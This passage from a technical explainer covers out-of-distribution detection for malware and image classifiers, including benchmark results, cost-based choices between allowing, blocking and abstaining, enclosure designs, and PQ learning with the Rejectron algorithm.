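These conditions help explain why OOD detectors can work on some datasets despite the impossibility results. They are less reassuring for security, where nobody can guarantee a minimum distance between benign files and an attacker's next file. Even with that guarantee, a detector can need an enormous amount of data. If familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube, dividing each side into ten parts produces 10 billion cells, most of which would need an example nearby. Real data usually fills much less of the space, but EMBER has 2,351 features rather than ten.

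### Tests that catch only the expected kinds of novelty

Researchers usually evaluate OOD detectors on images of new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues built a benchmark with four more kinds of unusual image in *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023): deliberately perturbed, computer-generated, corrupted (for example by noise or snow), and containing several known objects. The table shows the AUC of some scores for an ImageNet classifier. ViM combines features with class scores, and the last row combines five scores that take little compute.

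| Score | New classes | Perturbed | Generated | Corrupted | Several objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combined scores | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

ViM was excellent at detecting new classes but little better than guessing on perturbed images. The Mahalanobis distance over all layers was good at both but scored images with several objects as more familiar than ordinary ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that the tests reliably detect only the kinds of unfamiliar input that their designers anticipated. Results also depended on the classifier, and ViM's AUC on new classes fell to 0.82 with an older type of network.

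The combination performed more evenly because it learns which scores normally occur together. It can therefore detect an image whose confidence and distance are each ordinary but unusual as a pair.

These tests also work less well when inputs are deliberately perturbed. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 16 of them in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. None detected perturbed images adequately, although two based on Mahalanobis distance partly succeeded.

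### Where the tests are useful

Tests can reach an AUC of 0.95 or more when developers know what kind of novelty to expect, as the results on new classes show. They also need little extra computation. A classifier computes its softmax probabilities anyway, and combining five scores added only 19 to 25 percent to the computation needed to run the classifier. Li and colleagues themselves found that outlier exposure usually helped to detect new classes and that an extra class worked when later inputs resembled its training examples. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether developers can predict what will be unfamiliar.

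In security, a separate test can sometimes recognise unfamiliar inputs, at least roughly. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) protects groups of cooperating AI agents and uses an energy-based test to detect new attacks. It detected an average of 61.8 percent of attacks across four kinds that were absent from its training data, with a final false-positive rate of 4.8 percent. Detection was highest, at 71.5 percent, for attacks that flood an agent with text, which leave a distinctive pattern over time. It was lowest, at 52.2 percent, for attacks carried over from another type of task, because they resembled normal reasoning. Two systems without such a test detected 3.1 and 19.3 percent, though they also differed in other ways.

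Evidence for malware files is weaker. *MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC between 0.84 and 0.91 on five malware datasets for a method based on distances to known families. In one comparison, its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the maximum softmax probability. But the training data included some examples of the supposedly unfamiliar malware, so the results may not hold for families that nobody has seen. Kaya and colleagues tried a test for unfamiliar traces on customers' computers, but it also rejected many benign programs.

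Recognising that a whole batch of files has changed is much easier than judging one file. Suppose a score averages 0 for familiar files and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Its AUC for single files is only 0.56. The average over 1,000 files has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a batch of unfamiliar files would stand out by six standard deviations. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) detects changes in malware with tests that compare distributions in this way, without needing to measure the classifier's errors. Developers can use such a test to detect that a new toolchain has become common. It would almost certainly miss a single strange file from an attacker, which would shift the average of 1,000 files by only 0.0002.

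## Should a detector allow, block or abstain on unfamiliar inputs?

Even with a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs, developers would have to decide what to do with the inputs it flags. The detector can allow them, block them, or abstain, which means declining to choose a label and passing the inputs to a person or another system.

### The cheapest choice for one input

Let p be the probability that an unfamiliar input is malicious, and let M, F and R be the losses from a missed attack, a false alarm and a human review. If reviewers are always right, the expected loss is pM for allowing the input, (1 − p)F for blocking it and R for abstaining.

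Suppose a missed attack costs $10,000, a false alarm $100 and a review $20 (the numbers are invented).

| Chance of malice | Allow | Block | Abstain | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | $10 | $99.90 | $20 | Allow |
| 0.01 | $100 | $99 | $20 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $50 | $20 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $10 | $20 | Block |

Allowing is cheapest when p is below R/M, or 0.002. Blocking is cheapest when p is above 1 − R/F, or 0.8, and abstaining is cheapest in between. If nobody is available to review inputs, blocking becomes cheaper than allowing when p exceeds F/(M + F), or about 0.01. Review is worth having only if it costs less than MF/(M + F), about $99 here.

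If reviewers make mistakes, abstaining is the cheapest choice over a much narrower range of p. For example, if they miss 5 percent of malicious inputs, abstaining costs $20 + $500p, and blocking becomes cheaper once p exceeds 0.13 instead of 0.8. The point at which abstaining becomes cheaper than allowing hardly moves.

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) use a simpler scheme that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a fixed penalty of α, so abstaining is better whenever the chance of an error exceeds α.

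Estimating p is the hard part. The detector's score is unreliable in a blind spot, and tests for unfamiliar inputs measure how unusual a file is, not whether it is malicious. Developers could instead review a random sample of unfamiliar files. If 3 of 500 turn out to be malicious, the estimate is 0.6 percent, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. With the costs above, that range is too wide to determine whether to allow such files or review them.

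The probability p that an unfamiliar file is malicious also depends on the policy. Suppose 999 benign and one malicious unfamiliar file arrive each day, so p is 0.001 and allowing them is cheapest. If attackers notice the policy and send 20 malicious files a day, p rises to about 0.02 and allowing costs $196 per file. Blocking lowers p because attackers have little reason to send unfamiliar files that will be blocked, so most of the ones the detector blocks will be benign.

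Review costs grow with the number of unfamiliar inputs. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, MalConv escalated 29.9 percent of benign files from an unseen toolchain. Reviewing them by hand at $20 each would cost about $6 million per million benign files. But each review also produces a label in a region that had none, and the $20 is well spent if one reviewed installer lets the developers label the next thousand like it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists expert checks of a classifier's decisions and frequent retraining among the defences against attacks that have already happened.

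### Blocking everything outside a boundary

A detector that blocks unfamiliar inputs must label an input benign only if it lies in a bounded region around known benign data. This approach is called enclosure. Biggio and Roli class it as security by design, meaning that it should still help when the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

In the earlier example of inputs on a line, the benign inputs lay between 0 and 1 and the malicious ones between 2 and 3. An enclosing detector might accept only inputs between −0.2 and 1.2. It would still catch the malicious inputs if they all moved to 10 or to −10, whereas the threshold rule missed them at −10 and the interval rule missed them at both positions. But if the benign inputs moved to 10, the enclosing detector would block them all.

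Developers can build an enclosure with a one-class classifier, which learns from examples of one class only. A one-class SVM with a radial-basis kernel computes

g(x) = Σ αᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are benign training examples, none of the weights αᵢ is negative, and a positive score means "benign". The constant b has to be negative, or the classifier would accept everything. Suppose there are two benign examples, at 0 and 1, with γ = 1, both weights equal to 1, and b = −0.5. The score is 1.06 halfway between the examples, −0.11 at x = 2 and −0.5 at x = 10. The similarities vanish far from the benign data, so the classifier rejects the whole distant region. With an ordinary two-class SVM, b could have either sign.

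A one-class classifier doesn't use the malicious examples, which makes it less accurate on familiar inputs. In 2015, Biggio and others proposed a "one-and-a-half-class" design for spam and malware to recover that accuracy. Three classifiers first score each input: an ordinary two-class one, a one-class model of benign data and a one-class model of malicious data. A final one-class classifier, which has learned the region where the three scores of benign inputs usually fall, labels an input benign only if its scores fall in that region.

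Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, tested the design on 7,997 photographs. The detectors had to distinguish untouched photographs from ones that had been enlarged, smoothed with a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) or given more contrast. They were SVMs that used 686 features describing differences between neighbouring pixels. When choosing settings for the two first-stage one-class models, the researchers weighted a missed manipulation four times as heavily as a false alarm.

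The researchers then attacked 100 manipulated images for each task. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and changed pixels until the image just crossed the boundary. Such an attacker always succeeds eventually, so they measured how much the image had to change. The last two columns of the table give the mean squared change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

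| Manipulation | AUC, two-class | AUC, one-class (untouched images) | AUC, one-and-a-half-class | Change needed, two-class | Change needed, one-and-a-half-class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarging | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Median filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| More contrast | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The combined design lost almost no accuracy, and fooling it took 1.6 to 2.7 times as much change to the image. None of the images that fooled the two-class SVM fooled the combined detector. The improvement is modest, since a mean squared change of 0.60 is still far too small for a person to see.

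When the attack targeted the combined detector, it always succeeded, but it fooled the detector's one-class model of untouched photographs on only 1 to 23 percent of the images. The final classifier evidently gave a lot of weight to the two-class score, which the attacker could change easily. Accepting an image only if the one-class model also classified it as untouched would have stopped most of these images, although an attacker who knew of the rule would have targeted that model too.

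Enclosure works against blind-spot evasion because it leaves no distant region labeled "benign". In the toy table of signatures and packing, it would block the 78 malicious programs that reappeared packed and with an ordinary signature, since no benign program had both features. It cannot stop mimicry, because a mimic has the same features as benign programs inside the boundary.

The same boundary would also block a games publisher's first signed and packed installer. Barni and colleagues found signs of this problem even with small changes. After moderate JPEG compression (quality 85), which any website may apply to a photograph, the two-class SVM detected enlarged images with 90 percent accuracy and the one-and-a-half-class design with 88 percent. The one-class model of untouched photographs was only 71 percent accurate.

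The share of benign files that an enclosure rejects can grow quickly with the number of features. Suppose an enclosure accepts the most common 99.9 percent of benign values for each of EMBER's 2,351 features. If the features were independent, only 0.999²³⁵¹ of benign files, or 9.5 percent, would pass all the limits. Real features are strongly related, so more files would pass, but a workable enclosure has to account for those relations instead of limiting each feature separately.

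### Training the model to be unsure far away

Instead of adding a boundary, developers can change the training objective so that the classifier is unsure about strange inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise, in much the same way as outlier exposure uses real photographs. They minimised

average loss on training images + λ × average of log c(z) over noise images z,

where c(z) is the network's highest class confidence at z. With ten classes, the penalty log c(z) is lowest, at −2.3, when every class gets a confidence of 0.1. It rises to 0 when the network is certain. Half of the noise images consisted of random pixels and the other half of training images with their pixels shuffled. The researchers then blurred all of them, so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other as they do in photographs.

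The network may still be confident on images near the random noise images. In the worst-case version, the training program therefore searches around each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and applies the penalty to the image on which the network is most confident. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
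| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both methods removed the networks' confidence on plain noise without raising the error on ordinary images, but only the worst-case version kept confidence low on noise that had been searched for to produce high confidence. Neither made any difference on photographs of other kinds of object, which resemble the training images much more than noise does. In networks trained on handwritten digits, confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.24 on pictures of clothing but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on handwritten letters.

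The choice of outliers therefore largely determines where the confidence falls. Random feature vectors would be the easy choice for a malware detector, but a working program from a new compiler resembles the training programs far more than it resembles random numbers. The detector would probably treat it like the other kinds of object in the table. Adding real outliers has the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found with outlier exposure, including lower accuracy on new versions of familiar inputs.

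Networks trained with this method are still subject to the theorem about ReLU networks. In a test that scaled up noise until the network was 99.9 percent confident, worst-case training raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Only the digits network became practically immune, with a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵. When the scaled noise was brought back into the valid pixel range, the house-number network was still over 95 percent confident on half of it.

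A detector with a high blocking threshold allows files with middling scores, so low confidence helps only if the system acts on it. Developers would need a separate rule that sends those files to review, and that rule would also catch familiar files with mixed evidence.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Hardly any of these methods comes with a promise about inputs that an attacker chooses freely. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give one for detectors that may abstain. They call the framework PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which can be anything at all. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on everything outside S. Two quantities measure its performance:

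- rejections on ordinary data: the probability that an input from P lies outside S
- errors on test data: the probability that an input from Q lies inside S and h labels it wrongly.

An algorithm is a PQ learner if, given enough data, it produces a detector for which the sum of two rates is as small as desired with high probability, whatever the training distribution P and test distribution Q are. The two rates are how often the detector abstains on inputs from P and how often it makes errors on inputs from Q. The definition uses both because a detector could avoid all errors by always abstaining, or all rejections by never abstaining.

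Suppose, for example, that inputs are numbers and the malicious ones are exactly those in some unknown interval. The training data contain benign inputs at 1, 2, 8 and 9 and malicious ones at 4 and 5, so the interval must start between 2 and 4 and end between 5 and 8. A detector that abstains in those two gaps, blocks inputs from 4 to 5 and allows everything else never mislabels an input.

Now suppose the training data contain only benign inputs, at the whole numbers from 1 to 9. The malicious interval can lie in any of the ten gaps: below 1, between two neighbours, or above 9. Abstaining in every gap would be safe, but nearly every new benign input also falls in a gap, so the detector would be useless. Kalai and Kanade similarly note that abstaining whenever the training data do not determine the label can mean abstaining on every input, even if the distribution of inputs has not changed.

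Unlabelled test inputs solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 of them, with 55 between 6 and 7 and five in each of the other gaps. The detector abstains between 6 and 7 and labels everything else benign. The malicious interval fits into a single gap, so the detector makes at most five errors. Without the test inputs, there would be no way to tell which gap the attacker would fill, because all the gaps look the same in the training data.

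### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, extends this idea to other kinds of rule. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class, such as all intervals or all linear rules, and takes as input ε, the share of errors to tolerate.

1. Train a classifier h from the class that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the candidate rules that agree with h on all the training data, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still in S.
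3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of all test inputs, remove from S every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, use h on S and abstain elsewhere.

In the example with only benign training data, h labels everything benign, and we set ε to 5 percent. In the first round, the best c is an interval between 6 and 7, which disagrees with h on 55 of the 100 test inputs, so the algorithm removes that interval. In the second round, no interval can disagree with h on more than five inputs, so the algorithm stops.

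The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs in S, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs and the algorithm could not stop. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round removes a training input, so with enough training data S also contains nearly all other inputs from P.

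An ordinary training program can carry out step 2 using an artificial dataset. This dataset contains every training example n + 1 times, with h's label, and every test input still in S once, with the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the c required in step 2.

A version of the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the training data, the algorithm and h before choosing the test inputs, because Rejectron chooses S afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 77 percent on this mixture, but 0.8 percent when capital letters replaced the copies. A simplified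 relative of Rejectron trained a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and abstained on those that were clearly test inputs. It had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters in both cases.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals and 10 for linear rules with nine features. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from P, the error shrinks in proportion to d/n, while in PQ learning, errors and rejections shrink only in proportion to √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 100,000, d/n is 0.0001 and √(d/n) is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the PQ figure takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning.

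The intervals show where the square root comes from. With n benign training inputs and n test inputs, fewer than 1/ε gaps can each contain more than a share ε of the test inputs. Each gap holds about 1/n of ordinary inputs, so abstaining in these crowded gaps rejects up to about 1/(εn) of ordinary inputs. Lowering ε reduces errors but increases rejections, and the two are equal at ε = 1/√n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

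With d = 10, n = 100,000 and 95 percent certainty, the theorem's constants are large enough that it guarantees only that rejections stay below about 10 percent and errors below about 20 percent. These are worst-case limits, and actual results may be much better.

Kalai and Kanade recover the faster rate by using Chow's fixed penalty α for abstaining. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimize the average penalty on the test inputs under the worst rule that fits the training data. For the same 100 test inputs with α = 0.2, a detector that never abstains makes 55 errors in the worst case, an average penalty of 0.55. Always abstaining gives 0.20. The minimum is 0.15, which the detector reaches by abstaining on 50 of the 55 inputs between 6 and 7. Those abstentions add 0.10, and the worst remaining case of five errors adds 0.05.

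The expected cost per test input is at most

α × D + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where D is the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For d = 10 and n = 100,000 the last term is 0.0036. If α = 0.2 and D = 0.3, the whole bound is about 0.064. The faster rate is possible because the algorithm counts only costs on the test inputs and makes no separate promise about rejections on P. Developers who know their review costs may find this version more useful.

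### What the guarantee leaves out

A detector trained with PQ learning may abstain often on unfamiliar data. Its abstention rate on test inputs can be as high as its rejection rate on ordinary inputs plus D. If 30 percent of new files come from a toolchain absent from the training data, the detector may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions can affect some groups more than others, and that developers should not treat abstaining as a substitute for collecting representative data. With software, small developers who use unusual tools would probably wait for review most often.

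The guarantee also assumes that the same rule determines the correct labels in training and in use. If packed programs were mostly malicious last year and are mostly benign now, Rejectron can apply last year's rule to them without abstaining.

Mimicry causes a related problem, because no rule can be right about both a harmful program and a harmless one when they have the same features. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if even the best rule in the class can have an error of up to η on both P and Q, no algorithm can always keep both errors and rejections below √(η/8). For η = 2 percent, this limit is 5 percent.

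Rejectron also needs a batch of test inputs before it can choose S, but an antivirus product has to decide when a file arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a detector daily and flagging doubtful inputs afterwards, which helps with offensive images but may be too late for ransomware. The guarantee also limits only the share of errors, regardless of how serious each one is. At ε = 0.01, a batch of 100,000 files can contain 1,000 errors, so Rejectron protects against an attacker who repeats one trick thousands of times but not against one who sends a single file to a single victim.

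### Faster algorithms and decisions in sequence

Rejectron relies on a training program that finds the rule with the fewest errors. For many simple classes of rules, finding that rule is computationally intractable in the worst case, and training a neural network does not guarantee finding it. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms that avoid this intractability for several basic classes, including linear rules, by assuming that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution such as a Gaussian. The method repeatedly finds regions where almost all test inputs are outliers and abstains there.

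*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster way to do this for richer rules. Its algorithm first learns a classifier, then separates the inputs by the label the classifier gives them. In each group, it searches for a polynomial of the features whose average is far larger on test inputs than on training inputs. It abstains where that polynomial is large, then searches again. The algorithm covers, among others, rules of the form "unsigned and packed, or self-signed and very large, or ...". For these, the exponent in the running time used to grow with roughly the square root of the number of conditions, and now grows only with the square of that number's logarithm. However, the result assumes that every combination of yes-or-no features is equally common in training, which is far from true of software.

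Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) compare PQ learning with a cruder approach that accepts or rejects a whole batch of test inputs. They prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, any efficient batch algorithm can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When the batch algorithm rejects, it has distinguished test data from training data, and this provides a slightly informative test for single inputs. Combining many such tests divides feature space into regions where the batch algorithm accepts, regions with almost only test inputs, where the detector abstains, and regions with almost no test inputs. PQ learning is believed to be intractable even for linear rules, so judging whole batches without assumptions about the distributions is now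 believed to be intractable for them too.

As noted earlier, a changed batch is still much easier to recognise than a single strange file. The equivalence concerns whether an algorithm's running time stays manageable, and the conversion can require far more data. A PQ learner also does not have to recognise every strange input, because it may label one whenever the label is reliable.

Klivans and colleagues showed that efficient PQ learning of linear rules is possible for any distributions if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test data. An analyst can label any existing file, but the feature values the learner chooses may not correspond to any working program.

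*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that make repeated decisions by imitating an expert step by step, such as a car trained on recordings of human drivers. The car's training data includes the drivers' actions on dry roads but only video from snowy ones. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the recorded actions and a small set of alternatives that fit them equally well. The car follows the first policy until any alternative would take a different action, and then it stops.

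Applying Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but the data required would grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of a million for 1,000 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this factor for policies without randomness, provided the total cost of a run stays bounded. A behavioural malware detector makes a similar choice after each action of a running program, but the theorem covers imitating an expert, and nobody has yet shown that it applies to detection.
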